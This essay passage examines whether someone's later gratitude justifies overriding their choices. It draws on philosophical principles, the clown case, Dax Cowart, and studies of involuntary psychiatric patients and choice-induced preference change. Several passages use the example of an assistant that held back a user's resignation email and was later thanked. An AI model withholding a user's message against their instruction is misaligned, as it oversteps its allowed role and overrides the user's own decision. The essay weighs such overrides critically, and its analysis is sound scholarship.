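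An act can be justified by something it will cause, as surgeons justify operations by the health they produce. Harman considers the proposal that "I'll be glad" reasoning goes wrong because it uses a fact that depends on an act to justify that act. She replies that this diagnosis might miss some bad reasoning. Someone might prefer to have refrained from an act whether or not she did it, even though she ought to do it. Her preference doesn't depend on what she does, so the proposal doesn't explain what is wrong with using it as a reason to refrain. Harman leaves open whether such cases exist.

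The conversion is suspect because the process would produce approval whether the new belief was wise or foolish, so the approval can't help us decide which it is. The pianist's approval is also partly an effect of her lessons, but if they had been useless or cruel, she might well have grown up to say so.

### The clown whose father broke his legs

Howard moves from "I'll be glad I did it" to "you'll be glad I did it." She asks whether a decision is a morally permissible way to treat a particular person, which is a separate question from whether it is the best thing to do. A parent may choose a decent school over a slightly better one that would ruin the parent's own career. Other people may also have complaints, as when John loves his surprise party but it spoils the dinner his husband had planned.

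Her main example comes from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old man, one of the last of the Fratellini family of clowns, explained on television in Paris why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically. He added that people nowadays might take a poor view of that sort of thing.

Howard starts with a simple principle, Predictive Glad, and revises it to deal with cases like this. According to Predictive Glad, if I can predict that you will be glad I treated you a certain way, then I am permitted to treat you that way. This fails when your gladness will be irrational or uninformed. The revised principle, Full Predictive Glad, therefore requires that your gladness be reasonable and that you have adequate knowledge of your situation.

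She then replaces gladness with endorsement. Suppose a father gambles his child's modest college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy with the money and still think the father should not have risked it. Her principle of Future Endorsement requires that the parent be able to predict that the child will reasonably endorse the decision, much as in Gerald Dworkin's wager.

Howard sees several merits in Future Endorsement. It makes parents consider what their child will value rather than impose a supposedly objective benefit. It can also help when parents can't imagine the life they are choosing. Hearing parents don't know what it is like to grow up deaf, but they can ask deaf adults how they view similar decisions. Harman considers gladness a poor guide when it comes from attachment or from being unable to identify with a different self. Howard objects that discounting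 such gladness would exclude much of what parents hope for when they send children to piano lessons or take them camping, since these activities also help form the child's character.

But Future Endorsement doesn't rule out breaking the boy's legs. The old clown seems to approve of what his father did, and not just of how his career turned out. He knows what clowning is like, and his father, whose own legs had perhaps been broken too, could have predicted his approval. Howard thinks the principle fails because it considers only one possible future, when the father should also have asked how his son would feel if his legs were never broken.

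### Approval in both possible outcomes

Howard's final principle, Predictive Glad/Conjectured Regret, requires the person deciding to reasonably predict that the other person will reasonably be glad of the decision, and to reasonably conjecture that the other person would reasonably have regretted the alternative. An override may meet both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither.

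| | If nobody overrides, the person is glad | If nobody overrides, the person regrets it |
|---|---|---|
| If someone overrides, the person approves | Two-way approval, which settles nothing | Approval favours the override |
| If someone overrides, the person regrets it | Approval favours leaving the choice alone | Regret either way, which settles nothing |

Only the top right cell satisfies the principle. When thanks follow an override, we know that we are in the top row, but not in which column. If the user thanks the assistant for holding the resignation letter, we still don't know what the user would have thought if the assistant had sent it. The user might have spent a miserable year looking for work and wished that somebody had stopped the email, or might have found a better job by spring and been glad to have left. In the second case there is two-way approval, so the thanks do not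 favour the override.

The user may not know which column applies either, because they have lived through only one of the outcomes. Anyone who relies on the user's thanks also needs other evidence, such as the user's savings, the job market, or what happened to colleagues who resigned.

Stevie's case also involves two-way approval. Howard thinks Stevie would probably be glad to have grown up with or without an implant, whichever his parents chose. Rawls's converts are another example, since each would have been content to keep the old belief. Two-way approval doesn't require a change in anyone's character. Someone choosing between working on a paper and spending an evening with an old friend might be glad either way, because the paper would have progressed or the conversation would have been a welcome break. This suggests that the original inference about the paper depends on an unstated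 assumption that going to the movie would lead to regret.

Harman shows that two choices aren't both reasonable just because the person would be glad of either one. The fourteen-year-old will be glad if she has a child now, and also glad if she waits and has a different child in her twenties. But having the baby now would still make her life much harder, so she has to decide on grounds other than whether she will be glad.

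We can't break the tie by asking which outcome would make the person more glad, either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just managing. A fifth would leave her and the other children considerably worse off, and she knows she shouldn't have one. If she had the child anyway, she would find the thought of that child not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would be mildly glad to have been prudent. She would be more glad after the worse choice, because love produces stronger preferences than prudence does.

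Regret can also fail to settle whether we should override someone. Howard's example is Milo, the bored boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out. We can't use his later attitudes to decide whether to send him, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

The top right cell is the best case for the thank-you theory, but approval may not be decisive even there. Harman suspects that a reasonable aversion could lead someone to regret the right choice, just as love can make someone glad of a wrong one. She has trouble finding an example, since even a parent who was tortured to save their child could hardly regret it reasonably. Howard is less worried because she thinks attachments and aversions can both count when we compare the outcomes.

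A more serious problem is that Howard's principle assumes we already have the authority to decide for the other person. She concentrates on parents partly to set this question aside. Suppose Dougherty's Alfred, who lost his nerve about having his ear pierced, would be glad if his friend did it anyway and would regret going home without the earring. He fits the top right cell, but his friend is still not entitled to pierce his ear. The comparison can help parents choose between options that are theirs to decide, but it does not entitle anyone to override a competent adult.

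### Adaptive preferences

The clown doesn't fit the top right cell. If his father had left his legs unbroken, he would probably have been glad of that too, so he would have approved either way. Howard still thinks the father can learn something from comparing the two attitudes, because there is reason to distrust one of them. She draws on the philosopher Jon Elster's account of adaptive preferences, which people form unconsciously to fit the options open to them. The usual example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

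Other writers define adaptive preferences by the oppression that produced them, or count only preferences for bad options. Howard prefers Elster's account because it concerns how a preference arises, so she can criticize the father's reasoning without first persuading him that a comic walk is worse than an ordinary one. Even if he thinks clowning is the finest profession, he must admit that he is removing most of his son's other options to secure it. He therefore can't tell whether his son's later gladness will reflect the value of clowning or an effort to cope with having little else. He would have no such reason to doubt the gladness of a son with unbroken legs, which, other things being equal, favours leaving the legs alone.

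Adaptive preference differs from Harman's point about attachment. She thinks a deaf adult can be entirely reasonable in preferring his own life, and denies only that his preference settles what parents should do for the next baby. If his preference were adaptive, we would have reason to doubt the preference itself.

Howard doesn't think Stevie's parents have to regard his future gladness as adaptive. They can reasonably believe that deafness makes some goals harder to reach without removing them, and that many of the remaining limits come from how other people treat deaf adults. His gladness can then give them some reason to think declining the implant is permissible, but it doesn't settle the matter, because he would also be glad to have had the implant.

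The line between closing an option and making it harder to pursue is not very clear. A child who spends six hours a day at a ballet school from the age of eight also loses other possible careers, and we don't usually dismiss all her later enthusiasm as adaptive. More importantly, the father's act seems wrong simply because the injury counts against it, whatever the son comes to think of it. Even if we learned that the clown's gladness owed nothing to his reduced options, it would be hard to conclude that his father had been entitled to break his legs. Husak argued similarly about the reasons available to Billy's father at the dinner table.

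### Ronald Dworkin's endorsement constraint

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin of the parental wager) also gave endorsement a central place. He held that people must endorse their lives to benefit from them, as Wilkinson (2003) explains in *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*. On this view, attending church because the law requires it does not improve the life of a man who thinks worship is worthless. Critical paternalism, which tries to give people better lives than the ones they think good, would therefore defeat itself.

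This makes endorsement necessary for a benefit. The thank-you theory makes the much stronger claim that endorsement is sufficient for permission. But if the man eventually comes to value going to church, the constraint no longer shows that forcing him was pointless. Dworkin's answer was that an endorsement doesn't count if the means used to produce it weakened the person's ability to reflect critically on the change. This would exclude a conversion produced by drugs or terror but allow one produced by a teacher's arguments.

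*Liberalism and Paternalism* (1994) objects that Dworkin places arbitrary limits on endorsement after making concessions to paternalism that people later endorse. People hold many convictions without much reflection, and the law inevitably helps to shape them. Someone who grows up where dogfighting is illegal may find it disgusting without ever having considered an argument about it. If such unreflective approval can be genuine, it is not obvious why approval produced by a paternalistic law should count for less.

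Dworkin has a partial reply. His condition is about whether the means *reduced* a person's capacity to reflect, and someone can hold a conviction unreflectively while still being able to question it. A ban on dogfighting leaves people free to read, argue and campaign for its repeal, while terror makes it harder for them to think about the matter. The condition is harder to apply to young children, whose capacity for critical reflection is still developing and depends on the adults who shape their opinions.

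Wilkinson raises the different problem that the constraint gives no sensible verdict when people change their minds about the value of their lives. If a man hated his years in the church at forty and treasures them at sixty, we need to know which view determines whether they were good for him. We can't just assume it's the later one, because judgment can deteriorate. Wilkinson mentions Derek Parfit's example of poets who become worse critics of their own work as they age.

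Wilkinson also notes a more permissive view, on which approval that began in indoctrination can still be genuine, perhaps so long as the person now responds to reasons. This seems plausible as an account of whether an attitude is someone's own, but it doesn't show that the indoctrination was permissible. Rawls's converts might hold their new beliefs authentically and be open to every argument against them, even if no one had the right to convert them.

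### Protecting a future person with different ends

A better argument for taking future attitudes seriously applies when a person's ends are likely to change whether or not anyone interferes. A woman of twenty-five, for example, might care intensely about being young and want to spend her whole pension on travel. She knows that she may be poor at seventy and bitterly regret her choice, but she thinks the travel is worth it. She isn't confused or badly informed, so a soft paternalist would have to leave her alone. By seventy, though, she may reject the values that led her to that choice, and she is the one who would be living in poverty.

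Some of the usual objections to paternalism have less force here. People normally know their own values best, but a twenty-five-year-old has no special access to what she will value at seventy, and people who have watched many others grow old may predict it better. We also normally let people run their own lives so that they can live by their own values. But if she spends everything now, her youthful values will also determine how she lives in old age, when she may no longer hold them. Preventing this needn't express contempt for her judgment, because we can grant that her plan is rational by her present standards and still give some weight to the standards she is likely to have later.

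This is a case for limited measures, such as locking away part of her pension. It doesn't give the older woman complete authority over the younger one, because a judgment isn't better just because it comes later. The expected harm must be serious and fall after her values have changed. A tattoo she might come to find embarrassing wouldn't qualify. Others could instead let her spend the money and rescue her at seventy, which would interfere less, but they may reasonably object to the cost.

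Nobody can be sure that her values will change, and some people care mainly about their youth until they die. If she turns out to be one of them, the restriction will have denied her something she wanted without serving any values she came to hold. A defender of the restriction has to justify it by the risk, in the way we sometimes restrict conduct that endangers other people but turns out to harm nobody. It is hard to say in general how likely the change must be, and how bad the old age, to justify the restriction.

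This argument avoids the circularity in Rawls's case because locking the pension away doesn't produce the values by which she will later judge it. If her priorities change with age as expected, she will be glad if someone imposes the restriction and sorry if nobody does, which puts her in the top right cell of the table. The hardship she would otherwise face, judged by values that are by then her own, justifies protecting her, and it would be a reason to do so even if she never thanked anyone.

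## How many people thank those who overrode them?

Researchers have tested predictions of later approval most often in psychiatric hospitals, which override many people on similar legal grounds and can usually find some of them a few months later. Stone's theory drew legal interest early on, and Bloom, Shore and Treleaven (1979), in *Oregon's Civil Commitment Statute*, surveyed judges about it. But a judge at a commitment hearing sees the patient before treatment, so only former patients can say whether they became thankful.

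### The European study

The largest body of evidence comes from a project that recruited involuntary patients in twelve countries between 2003 and 2005. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analysed the records of 2,030 of these patients from ten European countries. Three months after admission, researchers interviewed 1,353 of them (66.7%) and asked them to rate the admission from 0, "entirely wrong", to 10, "entirely right". With scores above 5 counted as approval, 847 patients (62.6%) approved and 506 (37.4%) did not.

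The 37.4% includes people who chose the neutral score of 5. A separate analysis of the same project, which added Slovakia, found that at three months about 11% of patients chose 5 and about 27% chose a lower score, so only around a quarter thought their admission more wrong than right. Many patients held strong opinions, with nearly a quarter giving the maximum score of 10 and 13% giving zero.

In the same eleven-country data, approval rose from 55% at one month to 63% at three months, when it ranged from 46% in the Swedish city of Örebro to 86% in Naples. Differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for diagnosis, symptoms and social circumstances. The project covered only one to five hospitals in each country, and just 54 patients answered in Örebro, so these are not reliable national figures. But if later approval is what makes an override permissible, commitment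 was much easier to justify in Naples than in Örebro, even for equally ill patients.

McLaughlin and colleagues examined whether force on the ward affected patients' views of their admission. They counted medication as forced if staff held the patient down, or if at least three staff members strongly pressured the patient to take it. Of the patients who had received forced medication, 57.7% approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. After adjustment for diagnosis, symptoms at admission and country, their odds of approving were about a third lower. Seclusion and physical restraint showed no clear link with approval, but the sample included only 84 secluded patients, so the study could easily have missed one.

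The 57.7% figure reflects how patients rated their admission, not whether they approved of forced medication. Someone can think they belonged in hospital and still resent being held down for an injection.

### What the missing patients could change

A third of the European sample gave no interview at three months. We don't know what these 677 people thought, but we can work out how much their answers could matter. If *m* is the proportion of them who would have approved, approval in the whole sample is

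(847 + 677*m*) / 2,030.

If none of the missing patients approved, the approval rate for the whole sample is 42%, and if all of them did, it is 75%. For at least half of the sample to have approved, 168 of the missing patients, or about 25%, must have done so. That share is well below the 62.6% approval rate among patients who answered, so most of the 2,030 probably approved, though the data don't prove it.

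The patients whom researchers reached at three months resembled the original sample in age, sex, diagnosis and symptoms. This is only mildly reassuring, because none of these factors measures how angry a patient was with the hospital.

More patients were lost before the study began. The eleven-country analysis started with 4,651 eligible patients, but 728 left or absconded before anyone could approach them, 771 were too unwell and 826 refused. Of the remaining 2,326, 1,497 rated their admission at three months. If we extend the same calculation to everyone eligible, approval could be anywhere from 20% to 88%. Neither extreme is believable, but the people who refused or ran away were probably less favourable than those who stayed to talk. Someone who resents being locked in a hospital has an obvious reason to turn down a researcher.

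### Results from other studies

Katsakou and Priebe (2006), in *Outcomes of involuntary hospital admission*, reviewed eighteen studies in which between 33% and 81% of involuntary patients later regarded the admission as justified, the treatment as beneficial, or both. Patients who had improved more tended to take a more positive view. The range is hard to interpret because it combines answers to different questions, given at different times.

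A later English study recruited 778 involuntary patients from 22 hospitals and re-interviewed 396 of them a year after admission. Only 40% of those re-interviewed thought their admission had been justified. Nearly half the sample was missing, so the figure for all 778 could be anywhere from about 20% to 69%, depending on what the missing patients thought. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized* (Hustoft, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), a later account, gives the number re-interviewed as 96.

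Some of the gap between this 40% and the European 62.6% is probably due to differences between places rather than approval fading over the year. The two studies followed different patients in different hospitals, and at the one English site in the European project, in east London, approval was only 54% at three months.

In the English study, patients' satisfaction with their treatment in the first week predicted later approval, while diagnosis and symptom levels did not. Each extra point on a ten-point satisfaction scale was associated with 27% higher odds of later calling the admission justified. One explanation is that patients who are harder to please give low scores on both occasions. Another is that people judge the admission partly by how the hospital treated them, which would fit Stone's demand for a decent institution. If so, a hospital could earn more approval by treating patients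 more kindly, without getting better at deciding whom to commit.

Smaller and more recent studies don't agree on a figure either. *The recognition and expectations of ex-inpatients of mental health services* (Shiina, Ojio and colleagues, 2018) reports a web survey in Japan, where a prefectural governor can order someone into hospital. Of the respondents whose latest admission was of this kind, 19 (67.9%) thought it had been necessary. Respondents came from a marketing company's survey panel, so the sample probably leaves out many of those who did worst. Of the 45 who had ever been admitted this way, 22 supported the governor's power, compared with 237 of the other 334. Most of the rest in both groups were neutral, but experience of the power seems to go with weaker support for it.

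At the other extreme, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia at discharge. The hospital had admitted them because they were deteriorating, not because they were dangerous. None thought the whole admission had been necessary, and none saw it as an act of care. Some said they had improved, but credited good contact with staff and other patients. They thought support in the community could have kept them out of hospital. The sample is too small to show how common this view is, but these patients are close to the ones Stone wanted to commit.

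Thanks may be more common after treatment for anorexia. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* (2026) reviews several papers in which young patients came to appreciate compulsory treatment they had fought, particularly if they had good relationships with their carers and the treating team. Many patients interviewed in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026) later accepted that inpatient or involuntary care had been necessary, especially to restore their weight, but still looked back on it as a bad experience.

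### Patients who had said no

The European and English percentages cover everyone admitted involuntarily, including some people who had not refused. Hustoft and colleagues studied 3,051 admissions to Norwegian emergency wards in 2005 and 2006, of which 1,232 were involuntary. At intake, 29.7% of the involuntary patients said they wanted to be admitted. Doctors may have used compulsion in case these patients changed their minds and left. Patients can also be unsure of their status, and Hustoft and colleagues cite an earlier Norwegian study in which 41% of involuntary patients believed they were there voluntarily.

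A patient who wanted to go to hospital and later says it was right to go has not changed their mind. Norway was not among the European study's ten countries, but its figure gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose 29.7% of the European interviewees had also wanted to be admitted, and all of them approved at three months. Approval among the remaining patients, whose choice the hospital went against, would then be (62.6 − 29.7) / 70.3, or about 47%, which is less than a majority.

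Stone's theory is about that smaller group, and an American study came closer to isolating it. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner, Lidz and colleagues, 1999) used data from the MacArthur research network on mental health and law. Between 1992 and 1994, interviewers spoke to 433 voluntary and involuntary patients within two days of their admission to hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and to about 270 of them again a few weeks after discharge. Of 64 patients who had first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had first said they needed hospital changed their minds.

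The 52% figure, which writers often cite in support of involuntary treatment, includes people who had entered hospital voluntarily while doubting that they needed to. Among patients who were committed and had been sure they didn't need hospital, only about two in five changed their minds, while 61% still thought afterwards that they hadn't needed it.

Beck and Golowka (1988) had already found something similar in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*. They interviewed 104 patients at a state hospital, and 60 of them again at discharge. Nearly two-thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had at first doubted the value of being there, and 15 of these now thought the hospital had helped. That is again about two in five, which may be too high because the researchers were more likely to re-interview patients who had done well. The 15 were younger than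 the patients who didn't change their minds, had diagnoses of schizophrenia or mood disorder, and had improved by discharge. Beck and Golowka concluded that doctors should consider involuntary admission only for a major psychiatric disorder, and only where high-quality treatment is available.

Gardner and colleagues also describe a 1983 study in which John Kane's team interviewed 75 committed patients, picked out the 35 who objected most strongly, and found them more favourable near discharge. Such a shift can easily mislead. People with extreme opinions on one day tend to give milder answers on another, whatever has happened in between, so a group chosen for its strong objections will usually appear to become more favourable.

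Gardner and colleagues considered whether patients changed their answers about what they had needed because they were in a better mood by the second interview. A better mood should have made all their answers more positive, but their ratings of how much others had coerced them, how fairly people had treated them and how they had felt about the admission stayed much the same, and the coercion and fairness scores got slightly worse. The change therefore looks like a real change of belief, though some patients may have had private doubts all along and found them easier to admit once the argument was over.

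The stability of patients' feelings of coercion also counts against the thank-you theory. Patients could decide that they had needed hospital and still feel as coerced as before. Gardner and colleagues saw little sign that coerced patients were grateful, and thought "thank you" a somewhat misleading name for a theory that rests on such changes of mind. They compare these patients to people put through an ordeal by someone unjust or insensitive, who may come out of it stronger without owing thanks to the person responsible.

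### Patients who regained capacity

Stone's imagined patient says thank you after becoming rational again, but most follow-up studies don't check whether patients have regained their rationality. Researchers in London did, by assessing whether patients had the mental capacity to decide about their treatment, meaning they could understand the relevant information, appreciate how it applied to them, reason about it and express a choice. They followed up 94 patients who lacked this capacity at admission, reassessing them at discharge or after a month, whichever came first.

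Shah and Basu (2010), in *Coercion in psychiatric care*, report that 83% of patients who regained capacity approved of what the doctors had done. That is the best result for Stone in this literature, and legal compulsion seemed to make no difference to it. But it rests on only 35 patients, 29 of whom approved. Another 59 had not regained capacity, and of the 49 among them who could answer, 20 (41%) said the doctors had made the right decisions. Across both groups, approval is 58%, close to the European figure.

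This may explain some of the disagreement between studies, because samples with more recovered patients will tend to show higher rates of gratitude. It also makes the 83% hard to use as a forecast, since doctors can't know at admission which patients will recover their judgment within a month, and in London only 37% did.

Circularity is also a risk. To appreciate information about an illness, a patient normally has to accept that they might have it. Someone who still insists that nothing was wrong is therefore less likely to pass the capacity assessment and more likely to disapprove of the admission. The researchers assessed capacity before asking for patients' opinions, which kept those opinions from influencing the assessment, but the two measures would overlap even if the interviewer were perfectly impartial.

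### Needed, right, helpful or pleased

How many patients approve depends heavily on what researchers ask them, even within a single group. For *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* (2023), Shozi, Saloojee and Mashaphu interviewed 131 involuntary patients at discharge from two South African hospitals. While 61.8% said that their stay had been necessary and 58% felt relieved about it, only 36.6% were pleased, and 41.2% reported anger.

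| Patients and time of interview | What they judged | Favourable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ten European countries, three months after admission | Whether the admission was right | 62.6% |
| England, one year after admission | Whether the admission was right | 40% |
| Pennsylvania and Virginia, weeks after discharge | Whether they had needed hospital (only those who first said no) | 52% |
| American state hospital, at discharge | Whether hospital had helped (only involuntary patients who first doubted it) | About 40% |
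| London, after regaining capacity | Whether the doctors had made the right decisions for them | 83% |
| South Africa, at discharge | Whether the stay was necessary | 61.8% |
| South Africa, at discharge | Whether they were pleased about it | 36.6% |

Being pleased or relieved comes closest to gladness, although a patient can prefer having gone to hospital without taking any pleasure in it. "It helped" and "I needed it" are beliefs about the patient's condition. They give the patient a reason to be glad, and perhaps to endorse the decision, but a patient can hold either belief without being glad or endorsing the decision.

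Patients who say their admission was right may not be endorsing the compulsion. *Determinants of Quality of Life and Treatment Satisfaction*, a study of patients in long-term involuntary treatment, uses the English study's question, which asks whether they now think their admission was right or wrong but doesn't mention compulsion. A patient could answer 10 because hospital was the right place to be, and still believe that nobody should have forced them to go. The London question is better on this point because it asks about decisions that doctors made on the patient's behalf. Of the 21 London patients who had been under legal compulsion and regained capacity, 19 agreed that the doctors had decided for them when they needed it, which is about as close to endorsement as these surveys get.

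None of the questions measures whether patients waived any claim. A patient might call the admission right and still want compensation for a broken wrist, or call it wrong but have let the matter drop years ago.

Interviews that let patients answer at length show more clearly the difference between needing treatment and endorsing force. Some patients interviewed by Katsakou and colleagues thought their admission was simply wrong. Others were ambivalent. They thought they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had saved them from further harm, but that a shorter voluntary stay or help in the community might have done as well. These patients could rate their admission almost anywhere on a scale from wrong to right. Other patients endorse the compulsion itself. One patient in *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation*, a synthesis of interview studies,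 thought it would have been negligent to do nothing and called the experience "my first encounter with care".

Dax Cowart, a burn patient, is the best-known example of someone who was glad of the outcome but still objected to being overridden. In 1973, a gas explosion in Texas killed his father and left him blind, with severe burns over most of his body. He asked repeatedly to be allowed to die. His doctors continued the agonizing treatment for months, although a psychiatrist had found him competent to refuse it. Cowart survived, became a lawyer and married. He said he was glad to be alive, but he maintained that the doctors had been wrong to force treatment on him, and he campaigned for the rest of his life for a patient's right to refuse it.

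Cowart would count as a success for the thank-you theory in a survey about whether patients were glad to have survived, but as a failure in one about whether their doctors had been right to treat them. We can't attribute his objection to ignorance of what the treatment would achieve, because he was living the life his doctors had hoped to give him. His gladness is good evidence that survival turned out to be worth having. But he had thought for longer than almost anyone about whether doctors were entitled to impose it, and he concluded that they were not.

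### People the studies leave out

Every patient in these studies went to hospital, so their answers alone can't rule out two-way approval. To find out how common that is, researchers would need to follow people whom doctors considered committing but sent home. Randomly assigning people to commitment or release would give the cleanest comparison, but it would be very hard to defend ethically. A more realistic study might compare patients who happened to see a doctor who commits people readily with similar patients who saw a more reluctant one.

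The studies also can't include anyone who died. CRD, a British centre that appraises medical reviews, summarizes a review in which suicide was more common after involuntary than voluntary admission. CRD judged the underlying studies too poor to rely on, and the difference could arise simply because involuntary patients are more ill to begin with. Still, we can't assume that patients who killed themselves would have approved at the same rate as the survivors.

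Death also distorts the comparison in the other direction. If commitment prevents a suicide, the patient is alive to answer the question, but a person who died because nobody stopped them cannot say that they regret it. Likewise, if Cowart's doctors had done as he asked, he would not have lived to be glad or sorry about it. A survey about overrides that save lives can therefore include grateful survivors, but it can never include the people who might have regretted being left alone.

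### The pressure to show insight

Patients may also have a reason to say they approve. In psychiatry, "insight" means recognizing that one is ill and needs treatment, and doctors take it as a sign of recovery. Patients soon learn that saying "I needed to be here" is more likely to get them home than saying "you had no right". Of the European patients interviewed at three months, 152 (11.2%) were still in hospital, and the South African and Danish researchers interviewed patients at discharge. Researchers usually explain that they are independent of the ward and that the answers won't affect treatment, but a patient who has just spent weeks under compulsion may not believe them.

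Gardner and colleagues avoided much of this pressure by interviewing people who were back at home and under no legal compulsion to accept treatment. People can also feel pressure to withhold approval, since someone who has fought the staff for a month may find it humiliating to admit that the staff had a point.

A subtler difficulty is that researchers sometimes measure insight partly by approval. Shozi and colleagues found that 69% of patients with good insight felt relieved about their admission, against 40% of those with poor insight. But their insight scale takes into account whether the patient thinks the stay was necessary, and we would expect people who think they needed to be in hospital to be more relieved that they were there.

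The Danish patients said they had been angry or stressed, or even entirely well, and their psychiatrists could reasonably suspect that some were still too ill to see what had happened to them. That suspicion may be correct in individual cases. But if a hospital counts every thank-you as a recovered patient's judgment and every complaint as a symptom, no patient's answer could count against the hospital. To avoid this, it needs a test of recovery that doesn't depend on whether the patient agrees with the admission. It could check whether patients still hear voices, can follow an argument and can manage their own affairs. Some patients who pass that test will still say the hospital was wrong.

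## Does choosing something make people value it more?

A former patient who has recovered, gone home and has nobody to please might still approve of the admission just because it is over and nobody can undo it. Post-decisional rationalization means thinking better of an outcome because it is settled, without having learned anything new about it. If this is common and strong, two-way approval will also be common, and thanks will be weak evidence that an override was justified.

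Most experiments on this study people's own choices, so we need separate evidence about outcomes that somebody else chose. But after an override, the person overridden often goes on to make a choice of their own. By the time the user thanked the assistant for holding the resignation letter, they had decided for themselves to keep the job, and making that decision might have improved their opinion of the job.

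### Dissonance and hard choices

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict, and that they try to remove the conflict. He called the discomfort cognitive dissonance. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe Paul, who speaks out against cruelty to animals while enjoying a steak. Paul could give up meat, or he could decide that "ethical meat" does animals little harm. Researchers have mostly studied changes of opinion like the second.

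A choice can create the same discomfort. Someone who accepts one of two good jobs may remember that the other had a shorter commute and that the new boss seemed short-tempered. Neither thought fits well with having taken the job. Thinking better of the chosen job and worse of the rejected one would ease the discomfort. A close choice should produce more dissonance than an easy one, because the rejected option has more in its favour.

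Jack Brehm tested this in 1956 with what psychologists now call the free-choice experiment. It has three steps:

1. Participants rate a set of items by how much they like them.
2. They choose between two of the items.
3. They rate the whole set again.

Sharot and colleagues (2010) summarize Brehm's finding that participants rated the item they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives and measure it by adding the rise in the chosen item's rating to the fall in the rejected item's.

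Researchers usually compare hard choices, between two items the person rated about equally, with easy choices, between a liked item and a disliked one. Ratings of the chosen and rejected items typically spread further apart after hard choices, as dissonance theory predicts. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, list later studies that used music albums, foods, jobs and political candidates, and others that tested patients with amnesia, four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys.

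### Spread without a change of preference

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen pointed out that Brehm's experiment, by then more than fifty years old, can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change. A rating only roughly measures how much someone likes a thing, and their choice gives us more information about how much they like it.

Suppose a participant hurriedly rates two posters 5 out of 10 each, although her real opinion of them is 6 and 4. When the experimenter offers her a choice, she takes the one she likes better. She then rates both posters again, more accurately.

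| | First rating | True value | Second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster she chooses | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Poster she rejects | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The experimenter records a spread of 2, although the participant liked each poster exactly as much at the end as at the beginning. The second ratings don't have to be more accurate than the first to produce this spread. If they are just as noisy but err equally often in both directions, they will still average 6 and 4 across many participants like her.

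The size of this false effect depends on how closely choices follow preferences. If such participants pick the better poster 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2. If they pick at random, it is zero.

Chen and Risen also offer a proof that covers items with different first ratings. Let *d* be the amount by which a participant first rated item A above item B. If preferences are stable, they argue, the average gap at the second rating should still be *d*. But people who choose A will tend to like A more, relative to B, than people who choose B. The second gap should therefore be larger than *d* among those who choose A and smaller than *d* among those who choose B. In both groups, the chosen item's rating has risen relative to the rejected item's, so the experimenter counts both changes as spreading.

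Alós-Ferrer and Shi replied in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015) that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although they showed that it holds in a particular case. One doubtful step is the assumption that the average gap stays at *d*. A gap between two noisy ratings is partly due to chance and will tend to shrink when the items are rated again, just as patients chosen for their extreme objections tend to give milder answers later. This problem doesn't affect the poster example, where the first ratings were equal. Whatever the proof's exact limits, an experimenter who sees spreading in the original design can't tell how much of it the choice caused.

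Comparing hard choices with easy ones doesn't solve the problem. If someone has rated one poster 9 and another 3, we already know which they prefer, and their choice adds almost no information. Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment 10,000 times with imaginary participants whose preferences never changed. Hard choices produced a clear spread and easy choices no noticeable one, the same pattern researchers had taken as support for dissonance theory.

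A control group that never chooses doesn't necessarily help either. In a common version of the experiment, researchers exclude participants who choose the item they first rated lower, about a quarter of the total, and compare the rest with everyone in the control group. The control group therefore still includes people who would have chosen against their first rating, while the choice group no longer does.

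The same mistake appears in a study of four-year-olds by Egan and colleagues, which Chen and Risen discuss. Each child had seemed to like three items equally. The child chose between two of them, then between the rejected item and the third. Call the chosen item A, the rejected item B and the third item C. The children took B only 37% of the time in the second choice. The researchers compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting B had made it less attractive. But if a child has even slight preferences among the items, there are six possible orders, and choosing A over B leaves only three: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of those three, so a child whose preferences never changed would take B about a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37%.

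### What remains after the correction

To fix this problem, Chen and Risen had a control group make the same choice after both rankings. In their first study, 80 University of Chicago students ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. A choice can't affect a ranking that is already finished, yet those who chose last still showed an average spread of 1.75 places. Those who chose between the rankings showed an average spread of 2.20, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

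The students in that study made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters, so they may have had little to rationalize. Chen and Risen therefore told 100 students in a second study that they would definitely get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose last. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). If this estimate is right, choosing accounts for about half the spread that the traditional experiment would have measured.

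Another solution is to prevent the participant's preferences from guiding the choice. Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between two vacation destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen for two milliseconds, but the screen really showed nonsense letters. Participants still raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had picked, but showed no such change when a computer did the choosing. Johansson and colleagues (2013) used choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly switch what a person chose and many people don't notice. They too concluded that choices can affect later preferences.

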